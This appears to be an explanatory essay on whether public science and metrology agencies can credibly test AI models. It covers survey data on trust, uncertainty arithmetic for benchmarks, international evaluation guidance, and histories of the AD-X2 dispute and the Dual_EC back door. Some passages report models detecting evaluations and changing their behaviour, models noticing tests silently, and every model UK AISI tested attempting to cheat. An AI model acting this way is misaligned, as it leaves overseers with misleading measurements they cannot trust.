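In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the aim should be to trust people who deserve it and distrust those who don't. Public debate about falling trust tends to treat more trust as the cure, but she thinks trusting a dishonest doctor is worse than trusting nobody. Someone deserves trust in a particular task if they are honest, competent and reliable in it, and others need some way to tell whether they are. O'Neill doubts that publishing more always provides one, since a flood of information doesn't help readers who can't assess it. She also considers deception more damaging to trust than secrecy.

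For an AI tester, earning trust means publishing enough detail for a competent outsider to catch a mistake. Two pages explaining the choices behind a refusal rate would help that outsider more than 60 pages that omit them.

Cash and colleagues judge legitimacy by whether people feel that a process was fair. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, follows political theory and asks whether the people bound by a decision could understand and reasonably accept the reasons for it. A government could pass Cash and colleagues' test with good public relations. Rost also points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so an overseer with full access may still get a misleading result. An honest and widely trusted agency could therefore report wrong findings without knowing it.

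### Why regulatory science gets tougher treatment

*The Fifth Branch* (1990), by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compares academic research with the science that regulators use. Academic researchers publish in journals for other specialists to judge, and they can wait for more evidence if the existing evidence is unclear. Regulatory science often consists of unpublished studies, many of them by the companies whose products are under review. Regulators face legal deadlines, and an agency that waits for better evidence has in effect decided to leave things as they are. Scientists, courts, legislators and the press all examine the results, and the losing side has a financial interest in finding a flaw.

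Regulatory science relies heavily on agreed protocols and on audits of whether laboratories followed them. A regulator may prefer an older method whose rules both sides accepted before they saw the result, even if researchers prefer a cleverer new one. AI testing has many methods but few agreed protocols, so a developer that dislikes a result can nearly always find an expert who would have done the test differently.

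One US federal appeals court told judges to give less credence to "litigation science", meaning research produced for a lawsuit, than to research that existed before the lawsuit. Jasanoff (2007), in *Representation and Re-Presentation in Litigation Science*, criticises this way of screening evidence because it assumes that judges can recognise good science from outside, before the parties have argued over the methods.

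Evidence from an interested party can be good enough if someone else helps set the rules and can check the work. Drug companies pay for most of the trials of their own drugs, and regulators still use the results because they can review the plan in advance and inspect the records afterwards. Distrusting evidence just because an interested party produced it would also cast doubt on most of what is known about frontier models, since developers run many of the tests themselves as they prepare a release.

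### One result from four sources

Suppose that a model made by an American company refuses 98% of English requests for help with car theft and 80% of Swahili ones. Suppose also that both figures are correct and always come from the same test, and that only the name on the report varies.

If a developer reports a weakness in its own model, its engineers will believe the finding because they can read every reply. Outside researchers can check it only roughly, by sending similar requests themselves, and only once the model is on sale. Many others will discount it because the company is evaluating its own product, though less than they would discount a flattering result, since a company gains little by inventing a weakness. The report is relevant to the engineers who will fix the problem, but it has little legitimacy with regulators or the public because the company decided what to test and could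 have left Swahili out of the tests.

Nearly everyone trusts an agency more when it publishes its method. Researchers can repeat the test, and the developer can dispute how the agency counted and have others judge the dispute. The home regulator can cite the Swahili figure in public. The agency must still keep some of the test requests secret, or developers could train their models to refuse exactly those. Its weakness is that its findings may not be relevant. If nobody asked the regulator what it needed to know, it may receive an excellent study of car theft when it was worried about bank fraud.

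When an agency may not publish its findings, as has been the case for the US centre since the halt to published results in 2026, little changes for ministers. They know the agency and can ask it questions, and a private report may be more relevant to them because it can include details that would be dangerous to publish. The developer may also prefer a private report. But researchers, foreign regulators and ordinary users have nothing to assess except an assurance that testing took place. Secrecy doesn't make the agency dishonest, and it may be wise for a test about chemical weapons, but outsiders can't tell whether the agency is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

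Finally, a British agency publishes the result, and a Kenyan regulator reads it. The regulator may well find it credible, perhaps more so than anything it could produce with its own budget. But if the translators used textbook Swahili, the 80% may not hold for young people in Nairobi, who mix Swahili with English. Kenya also had no say in the choice of test, so the regulator, like the southern African farmers, may wonder whose problem the foreigners were trying to solve. In Washington, officials who see foreign regulation as a threat to American companies might suspect the British agency of bias. An American who thinks the US government protects its AI companies might trust the British result more than a domestic one because the British agency has no stake in the company's success, which is also why the officials might distrust it.

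The four reports contain the same numbers, but readers can't treat them alike because they lack full information. The publishing agency's advantage is largest among readers with no access to the model and no contacts in the ministry.

### Whom Americans say they trust

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security. Asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% of adults chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Many chose more than one tester, so the figures add up to more than 100%. A public science agency could count as either independent experts or the government, the two most popular answers.

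In other surveys, how well the government does depends on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). It first gave them a sentence for and a sentence against letting government experts test for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" and 59% supported it, while 23% opposed it. Asked whether the government or companies should lead and check safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose companies. That question offered no independent option.

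The same month, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model, Verasight asked 1,690 adults "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Thirty percent picked the government, 14% picked Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People seem surer about how testing should work than about who should do it, since 89% of the same respondents supported making companies publish their safety test results and 89% supported review by independent evaluators before release.

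Surveys on whom people trust to run AI, or to make decisions about it, give different results again. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, from November and December 2025, on whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Independent experts got 43%, the federal government 20% and AI companies 15%. An AI developer paid for the survey, but the result does not favor developers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from spring 2025. Asked about increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?", respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose a type of institution, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

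The surveys agree that Americans rank AI companies low on trust and like the word "independent", but this is weaker support for public science agencies than it might seem. None of the questions names NIST or a similar agency, so we can't tell whether people see one as independent experts or as part of the government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* finds that only 44% of Americans trust the government a lot or some to regulate AI effectively. The surveys also covered only Americans, so they don't show how Australians see CSIRO or the British see NPL.

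Regulators, developers and other governments, rather than the general public, are the main audience for a test result because they decide whether to act on it, and nobody polled them. Even a well-informed answer to a poll would show only whom people trust, not whether that tester is any good. It would also show trust before the tester had reported anything unwelcome. The Newfoundland fishermen's quarrel with the government's scientists grew out of particular estimates that contradicted what the fishermen were seeing in their own nets.

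## What measurement science can and cannot give AI evaluation

The third premise in the case for public science agencies is that their measurement methods carry over to AI. The national metrology institutes have the best claim to such methods because they long ago dealt with a problem that AI testers still face. Nobody can look up the true mass of a weight to see whether NPL got it right, just as nobody can easily check an AI tester's finding about chemical weapons. People trust NPL's figure anyway, mostly for reasons other than its reputation.

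### Where a metrology institute's authority comes from

A measurement needs a defined quantity, which metrologists call the measurand. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by NPL staff, quotes the standard definition of a measurand, the "quantity intended to be measured". For mass, the definition is very firm. A kilogram used to be the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. In 2019 governments redefined it by fixing the value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so a well-equipped laboratory anywhere can now produce a kilogram without the cylinder.

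A hospital's scale depends on traceability, the chain of comparisons back to the national standard. NPL measures a reference weight, a calibration company compares its own weights with that one, and a technician uses the company's weights to check the hospital's scale. Suppose these steps add uncertainties of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 milligram. Because independent errors sometimes cancel, metrologists combine the uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 1.05 milligrams. Nearly all of that comes from the hospital's own scale, so a better national standard would barely improve the measurement.

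Metrologists usually report a measurement with an expanded uncertainty, a margin wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. They consider a result incomplete without one.

A food laboratory that tests for fat or vitamins can check its method against a reference material, a sample whose contents an institute has carefully measured. NIST sells peanut butter for this purpose, at hundreds of dollars a jar. The laboratory tests the jar as it would any other, and if its result doesn't match the certified value, it knows its method is at fault before it misjudges a product.

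The institutes also check one another under their mutual recognition arrangement, which the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up and their directors signed in 1999. They measure the same objects or samples and publish how far each institute's result was from a shared reference value. Even poor results go into a public database under the institute's name. The institutes also let foreign colleagues review the capabilities they claim. In return, they recognise one another's calibration certificates.

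These comparisons build trust, much as a track record does elsewhere. If American and Chinese metrologists measure the same piece of metal and get the same answer, it's hard to think of a motive they would share for getting it wrong. The comparisons also reveal disagreements. Laboratories that independently derive the kilogram from the Planck constant don't yet agree closely enough, so since 2021 the institutes have used a consensus value.

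### One model in two laboratories

Suppose two institutes each draw 500 questions at random from the same large pool of hard chemistry questions and give them to the same AI model. The model answers 60% correctly at one institute and 72% at the other. Could the gap be due to chance?

Scores unavoidably depend partly on luck, because one laboratory may happen to draw easier questions. When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard uncertainty from the draw is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.6 and n = 500, this is about 2.2 percentage points, and doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of about 4.4 points. For the laboratory that got 72%, the expanded uncertainty is about 4.0 points.

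To compare two results, metrologists often use a statistic called E_n, which divides the difference between them by their combined expanded uncertainty:

E_n = (72 − 60) / √(4.4² + 4.0²) ≈ 12 / 5.9 ≈ 2.0

The laboratories' results agree within their stated uncertainties if E_n lies between −1 and 1, so at 2.0 they do not agree. If the random choice of questions were the only cause, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts. So either at least one laboratory left a source of error out of its stated uncertainty, or the laboratories measured different things. E_n doesn't show which laboratory is wrong, and there is no certified value for a chemistry score to check the results against.

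The calculation assumes that each laboratory drew its own questions. In a publication that NIST's *New Report* introduced in February 2026, the US centre and another part of NIST distinguish two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. Testers often report one percentage without saying which kind they mean, although the two have different uncertainties.

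If both laboratories had used the same 500 questions, the choice of questions would add no uncertainty, leaving only the model's own inconsistency. If the model always got 275 questions right, always got 175 wrong, and had an even chance on each of the other 50, it would still score 60% on average, but the expanded uncertainty on that fixed set would be only about 1.4 points. If the other laboratory's figure were similar, E_n would rise to about 6. NIST found the same pattern in real data, where the usual error bars were much too wide for a fixed benchmark. Two institutes that relied on those error bars could conclude that their results agreed when they didn't.

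NIST's statisticians also fitted models that estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their scores varied more from problem to problem. A tester who wants a more precise result should therefore add new table problems and repeat the same logic questions, an ordinary practice in metrology that carries over well to AI.

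### How the setup changes the score

A 12-point gap can arise even when a laboratory is careful. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both scores that month.

Both scores are valid. The 70.3% score is better for ranking models because ARC Prize applies the same setup to all of them. The 100% score is closer to what the model can do when someone works to get good results from it, which is what a security official would want to know. A metrologist would call these two measurands, meaning two different quantities to be measured, and problems arise when a newspaper or a minister quotes either one as "the" score.

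Smaller testing choices also affect scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union, covers many of them. A model can do better with more time to reason. Companies that host the same model may run it in compressed forms or limit how much text it can read. Answers vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero. Some testers count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a model with a 30% chance on each attempt scores 30% with one attempt and 83% with five.

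Testers who want to know the most a model can do must also adjust their prompts to bring out its ability, which is called elicitation. If they tune the prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, that score will be too high. The network therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

This makes the result more uncertain because fewer questions are left to measure it. A laboratory that starts with 500 questions may have only 125 left, which doubles its expanded uncertainty from 4.4 points to 8.8. If both laboratories in the example did this and still got 60% and 72%, E_n would fall to about 1.0, which is the limit. They would then appear to agree, or nearly so, only because their results had become less precise. A laboratory that claimed an uncertainty of 50 points would agree with almost everyone, so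 a comparison is informative only if the uncertainties are small enough to reveal meaningful differences.

Metrologists already know how to handle quantities that are defined by the measurement procedure. To find the Rockwell hardness of hard steel, engineers press a diamond cone into it under a fixed load and measure how deep it goes. A different cone or load gives a different number, and there is no natural unit of hardness. Even so, NIST maintains a hardness standard and sells steel blocks of certified hardness so that other laboratories can check their machines.

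This looks like the most promising approach for AI testing. Institutes could fix every detail of a procedure, including the prompts and the number of attempts. In place of the steel block, they could use an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and keep. Each laboratory would test the stored model first, and would trust its results on new models only if it got the expected score. The network recommends a weaker version of this, in which testers check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's own scores or other published ones. That will catch a badly broken test, but when the developer's figure is the only one available, it means checking the test against scores from the developer whose model is being tested.

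### What does not carry over

Rockwell hardness is useful because engineers have a century of experience relating it to how steel wears and breaks. Nobody has similar experience relating an AI model's score on a chemistry test to the harm the model could do, and there is no agreed unit for "dangerous capability".

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI attributes such as capability and robustness are at best "partially overlapping or ill-defined". Capability scores don't add up as lengths do. Two models that each answer half the questions on a test don't make one that answers them all. Even ranking models is difficult, because one may be better at virology and another at breaking into computers, and which is more dangerous depends on how much weight the tester gives to each skill. In Perrier's view, what counts as capability depends partly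 on how people choose to measure it.

This need not be permanent. Instrument makers sold thermometers for more than a century before Lord Kelvin proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. They made much progress by getting their instruments to agree with one another, without a settled theory of temperature.

Keller, Steed and Bergman, who are testers at the US centre, write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured. A developer may claim that its model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured only how often it answered maths problems correctly. A model could do well on such a test by recognising familiar problems.

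Uplift studies come closer to answering the question that worries ministers. They measure how much an AI system improves what people can do, usually by comparing randomly chosen groups with and without it, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Suppose that 40 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task using only an internet search, and 40 others can also use the model. If 10 people in the search group and 16 in the model group succeed, the success rates are 25% and 40%. The expanded uncertainty on that 15-point gain is about 21 points, so the model may have made no difference. To reduce the uncertainty to 5 points, the testers would need nearly 700 people in each group.

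The international guide to measurement uncertainty covers quantities such as mass, but many AI results begin as categories. In the car-theft test, a person or, more often, another AI model has to sort every reply into "refused" or "helped". If 50 of the 500 replies in Swahili are borderline, the grading rule alone can move the refusal rate by ten points. Bilson and colleagues point out that neither the guide nor metrology's standard vocabulary deals with uncertainty about unordered categories like these. They propose assigning a probability to each possible category and carrying it through later calculations, so that a borderline reply might count as 70% a refusal. They demonstrate this on satellite maps of land cover and on the detection of irregular heartbeats with wearable devices. In both cases someone could check the true category, whereas whether a chatbot's half-hearted warning amounts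 to a refusal is partly a matter of definition.

AI tests can become outdated within months. A good brass weight hardly changes from one year to the next, so its calibration certificate stays useful. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, a model scored 100% on the adapted setup. Testers call a test saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Other tests stop working because their questions leak into training data. Testers can keep their questions secret, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes exclusive data that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will also keep secret. However, other laboratories can't repeat a test without its questions. Metrology institutes can spend years on one comparison, but an uplift study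 that took a year to recruit 1,400 people would probably report on a model that its developer had already replaced.

Finally, unlike a weight on a scale, an AI model can act in ways that distort its own measurement. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, so a high score may show only that a model found a way around the task. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rost warned that a model may also behave differently once it detects a test, and the network adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

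If a model behaves better when it is tested, asking 5,000 questions instead of 500 would cut the sampling uncertainty to about a third but would not reduce the error caused by that behaviour. Metrologists routinely deal with systematic errors. For example, they correct for the slight lift that air gives a weight because they know the density of the air. No one knows how large a correction to make for a model that may be behaving better because it is being tested.

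### The choice of what to measure

Even a perfectly measured quantity may be the wrong one to measure. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks come to define what counts as success, and that representing complex human and social matters as mathematics can contribute to "a fallacy of objectivity", in which a number looks neutral because it is a number. A benchmark can show how often an AI tutor gives the right answer but not whether pupils who rely on it learn less. The paper's co-authors include staff of NPL and CSIRO, so the criticism doesn't come only from outside metrology.

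Developers also have a stake in what gets measured. In the car-theft test, a developer with a strong record in English would want most of the ten languages to be European.

Metrologists can reply that they have never claimed the choice of what to measure was neutral, since the user's purpose determines it. Their job is to define the quantity in enough detail that another laboratory would measure the same thing, and to count any vagueness left in the definition as part of the uncertainty. When Utah lowered its alcohol limit for most drivers from 0.08% to 0.05% in 2018, nobody had to recalibrate a breathalyser, because the quantity being measured stayed the same. Similarly, NIST leaves evaluators of AI accuracy to choose a measure that fits their goals, and asks them to state their choice and assumptions.

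This reply works for blood alcohol because only the limit was in dispute. With frontier AI, people also dispute what to measure. One tester might define danger in chemistry as the share of expert questions a model answers correctly, and another as how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory. A developer whose model scores well on the questions but barely helps novices will prefer the novice test. Precise definitions are useful because they let everyone see this disagreement, but they can't resolve it.

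Official statisticians have dealt with value-laden measurements for decades. Under the international definition, a person who does one hour of paid work in a week counts as employed, which many people find absurd. Unemployment figures are still broadly credible, largely because the definition is public, countries agreed on it together, and a minister who dislikes a figure can't easily change the definition. So the credibility of a value-laden measurement depends a good deal on who agreed to the definition and how hard it is to change. AI testing is weak here. Keller and colleagues note that researchers and developers typically evaluate AI systems with little involvement from the public or others with a stake in the result.

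### Agreeing on methods internationally

AI testing's closest equivalent to the metrologists' arrangement is the network behind the *Best Practice* guidance. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

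In February 2026 the members announced eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- publish methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work
- match the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday use
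- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state uncertainties and design tests whose results hold outside the laboratory
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few competent testers would object to any of these. The advice on languages is perhaps the least routine. As a member, Kenya has a say in methods, unlike the Kenyan regulator in the earlier example.

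The questions that members left open are harder. One is whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Others are what to prioritise on a limited budget, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems, meaning products that combine a model with other software. Several of these questions are partly political. For example, a risk model for chemical weapons includes a view about who might build them and what is stopping them now.

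UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that some members have since offered. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold material such as test data on chemical, biological and cyber dangers. France's suggests first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

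The *Best Practice* guidance, which the network completed in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul, is more specific but deliberately narrow. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly tests of what models can do. It leaves out uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and how to interpret results. It also explicitly excludes refusal testing, which includes the car-theft test. Tests of AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal, are outside its formal scope too, although the network says much of the advice applies to them and plans to give them particular attention next.

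The network also differs from the CIPM arrangement in what its members commit to. Metrology institutes publish results that can embarrass them, while the network has mostly published advice. The joint test across languages led by Singapore, Japan and the UK is the closest it has come to a formal comparison. Members' reasons for taking part may differ too. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the US centre's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and promises that the centre will advocate for US interests. National metrology institutes have always had national interests too, but the definition of the kilogram leaves no room for a national version. Nothing comparable yet constrains a government that wants an AI test to suit its own companies.

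### National programmes

Much of the network's guidance builds on *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), a draft the US centre released on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, drawing on its work with leading American AI companies. It invited comments until 31 March but did not plan to publish them, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who asked for which changes.

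In November 2026 the centre followed it with a draft on uplift studies, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Common practices would help because results are harder to compare when each team designs its own tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found that shared libraries of standard tasks were among the remedies already emerging.

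Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), instead presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A hospital and a bank using the method would each get results relevant to their own work but would find it hard to compare them. NIST may well be right to offer both kinds of guidance, but only the kind that sets a common procedure could support anything like a mutual recognition arrangement.

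In Britain the work falls largely to NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement. Its contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs from April 2026 to March 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). The department awarded the contract directly to NPL, which it owns. The centre is to research good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems. It is also to encourage new testing tools, support companies that develop products for checking AI, and share knowledge across the field. NPL held the official launch on 10 November 2026, and the programme included talks on measurement protocols for AI (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*).

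The sum comes to about £2.6 million a year, against £66 million a year for UK AISI, so the centre can hardly aim to test every frontier model. It could do the slower work that AI testers tend to skip, such as defining quantities and working out uncertainties. NPL also supports police forces' use of facial recognition by testing how performance varies between demographic groups. This kind of AI suits its methods because each test has a right answer, as two photographs either show the same person or don't. It is unclear how far the centre's work will extend to frontier models. When NPL announced the centre in January 2026, its chief executive called it an "independent national resource", while the AI minister stressed that it would speed up the adoption of AI.

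China's central government has also taken up AI metrology. On 28 May 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported a guideline from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning body. In *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, an article in a state newspaper, Tang (2026) says the guideline targets industrial bottlenecks, including algorithmic "black boxes" and a shortage of data. The market regulator presented it as a shift from expanding computing power and industrial scale towards improving quality. That regulator is already responsible for both measurement and enforcement, since it oversees China's metrology system and enforces product quality and competition law.

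China doesn't belong to the AI testing network, but its national metrology institute takes part in the CIPM arrangement, as do NIST and NPL. If someone defines an AI test precisely enough for a formal comparison, American, British and Chinese laboratories already have a procedure for running the comparison and a public database for the results.

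## Independence, tested in two earlier disputes at the US standards agency

Good measurement methods are of little use if a minister can bury the results or another agency can interfere with the work. The case for public science agencies therefore also assumes that they are independent enough of government. People will argue about how independent a body is overall, but independence has parts that anyone can check, mostly by reading a law, a budget or a written agreement:

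- legal basis: whether a law sets out the body's functions, or a minister can change them at will
- budget: who decides how much money it gets, and how far ahead
- appointment and dismissal: who chooses its head, and on what grounds they can remove that person
- choice of tests: whether it can start a test that nobody requested, or turn down a request
- right to publish: whether it can release a finding that its minister dislikes
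- duty to consult: which other agencies it must ask before it decides, and whether they can block it.

A body can be more independent in some respects than in others. CSIRO, for example, has its own Act of Parliament but must follow its minister's directions.

NIST has had two serious disputes over its independence from government. In 1953 the commerce secretary forced out its director after its scientists found a commercial product useless. Half a century later, NIST published an encryption standard that probably contained a back door for an American intelligence agency.

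### A battery additive

In 1953 NIST was still called the National Bureau of Standards. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's own history of the dispute, reports that the agency spent about $25,000 a year testing products for regulators, or 0.05% of its budget.

Car batteries of the time often failed through sulfation. As a battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging removes them. If the battery sits discharged for a long time, the crystals grow large and hard, and it will barely take a charge. Slow, repeated charging can often revive it. Many companies sold powders they said would help. The Bureau had tested such additives since 1919 without finding one that helped, and in 1931 it published this result in a circular for the public that named no brands.

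Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. He hired Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook, and asked the National Bureau of Standards to exempt AD-X2 from its general verdict against battery additives. The Bureau's chemists found that the powder was nearly all magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, the main ingredients of Epsom salts and Glauber's salt. They had tested the same mixture many times under other names.

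The Bureau's scientists always compared treated cells with untreated ones. They needed to, because the AD-X2 packet came with sensible instructions, such as cleaning the battery posts and charging slowly. A customer who followed them might well see a dead battery revive and credit the powder. In one six-month experiment, the scientists left one cell untreated in each of five badly sulfated batteries and found no benefit from AD-X2 or similar mixtures. Later tests for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which polices mail fraud, gave the same result.

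In 1952 the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, tried to settle the matter with a procedure that Ritchie had supplied. Staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people couldn't tell the treated plates from the untreated ones. Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had changed his rule for when to replace some of the acid with water. The change was sound, because AD-X2 made the acid slightly denser, so under the original rule the treated batteries might have received extra water, which would have made the comparison unfair. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to the change, but nobody had put it in writing.

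Ritchie also organised his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators contacted the Bureau in the second half of 1951. Staff of the Senate's small business committee then persuaded the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests. MIT's team found some differences between treated and untreated cells but drew no conclusion about whether AD-X2 was worth buying. The committee's staff released the results with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist Ritchie had hired, who claimed they proved AD-X2 valuable. When Bureau scientists checked MIT's work, they could confirm only one of its eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles, and this happened only in acid so weak that the battery was nearly flat.

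The number of satisfied customers troubled the senators most. Edward Thye, who chaired the committee, couldn't believe that so many businessmen would keep reordering a useless powder. Astin answered that a fleet owner's experience would be meaningful if he treated half his batteries and compared them with the rest. Martin (2025), a historian of science, points out that each layer of laboratory control and statistical analysis made the finding more credible to scientists but gave sceptical laymen one more thing to doubt.

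The critics also had some fair complaints. The Bureau's policy was never to condemn a product by name, but in August 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against misleading advertising, publish a statement naming AD-X2. The group distributed 50,000 copies. A Bureau official had also asked the group whether to update the 1931 circular. During 1951 Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000. The Bureau had seriously harmed a small company although it had no power to punish anyone, and if its scientists had been wrong, Ritchie would have had few ways to fight back.

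### The director's dismissal

The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953, and Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became commerce secretary, which gave him oversight of the Bureau. He was a director of a company that had used AD-X2 and liked it. In February the Post Office stopped Ritchie's mail on the grounds that it was fraudulent, and Weeks helped get the order suspended three days later.

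On 4 March Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the Bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. A department official told the Bureau to burn its latest circular on them, but the two sides agreed to lock the copies away instead. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case anything happened to it. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), completed that April, has a notice on the cover that only the Commerce Department may release it.

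On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". Weeks had the legal power to do this because the director served at the president's pleasure, but no new administration had ever asked a director to resign.

Scientists reacted at once, and as many as 400 Bureau staff threatened to leave. The Bureau also had about 2,000 people working on weapon fuzes and guided missiles, and the official in charge of them warned that resignations would set back the missile programme. The American Physical Society, whose president was Enrico Fermi, protested publicly. Its members gave Astin a platform on 1 May, when he spoke to some 500 physicists about the Bureau's values, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend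 Federal Science* (2024).

The decisive pressure on Weeks probably came from the National Academy of Sciences. He wanted the Academy to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation took effect. He then asked the Bureau's visiting committee, a statutory group of outside scientists, to suggest candidates for director. The committee unanimously recommended Astin, and Weeks reinstated him in August.

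The Academy's committee reported at the end of October, after Astin had got his job back. It called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The verdict changed little outside science. The Post Office had already cancelled its fraud order, citing conflicting evidence. A Federal Trade Commission examiner later decided that customers' testimony counterbalanced the laboratory results, and the commission dismissed its complaint in 1956. Martin concludes that the scientists won a political and institutional victory, not a factual one.

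Martin also thinks the result might have been different under another director. Astin was courteous and kept his politics quiet. His predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who left in 1951 after political attacks during the Red Scare. If Martin is right, the campaign protected Astin more than the office of director, and the president could still dismiss a director at will.

The Bureau had less success with publication. According to its history, the department apparently never lifted the ban on distributing the additive reports. In 1946, after Georgia's governor complained on behalf of would-be distributors, an earlier commerce secretary had withdrawn a letter in which Condon corrected magazine articles that overpraised a waterproof paint. Nobody had questioned the Bureau's results on the paint. The Bureau kept its director after the AD-X2 dispute but eventually gave up testing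 commercial products, the kind of work that had caused the dispute.

### A random-number generator with a back door

When a phone connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key and use it to scramble their messages. The key has to be unpredictable, so computers make it with a random-number generator. A typical generator keeps a hidden number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can work out every later output, so it must be practically impossible to work backwards from an output to the state.

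Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC, was a generator of this kind in a standard that NIST published in 2006. It used two published constants, P and Q, which were points on an elliptic curve. Such points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it on a well-chosen curve. Dual_EC multiplied its state by Q to produce an output and by P to produce the next state.

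Whoever chose the two constants could build in a secret link between them. It works like this, with small ordinary numbers in place of points on a curve:

1. The designer picks Q = 4 and a secret number, 3. He multiplies them to get P = 12, then publishes P and Q but not the 3.
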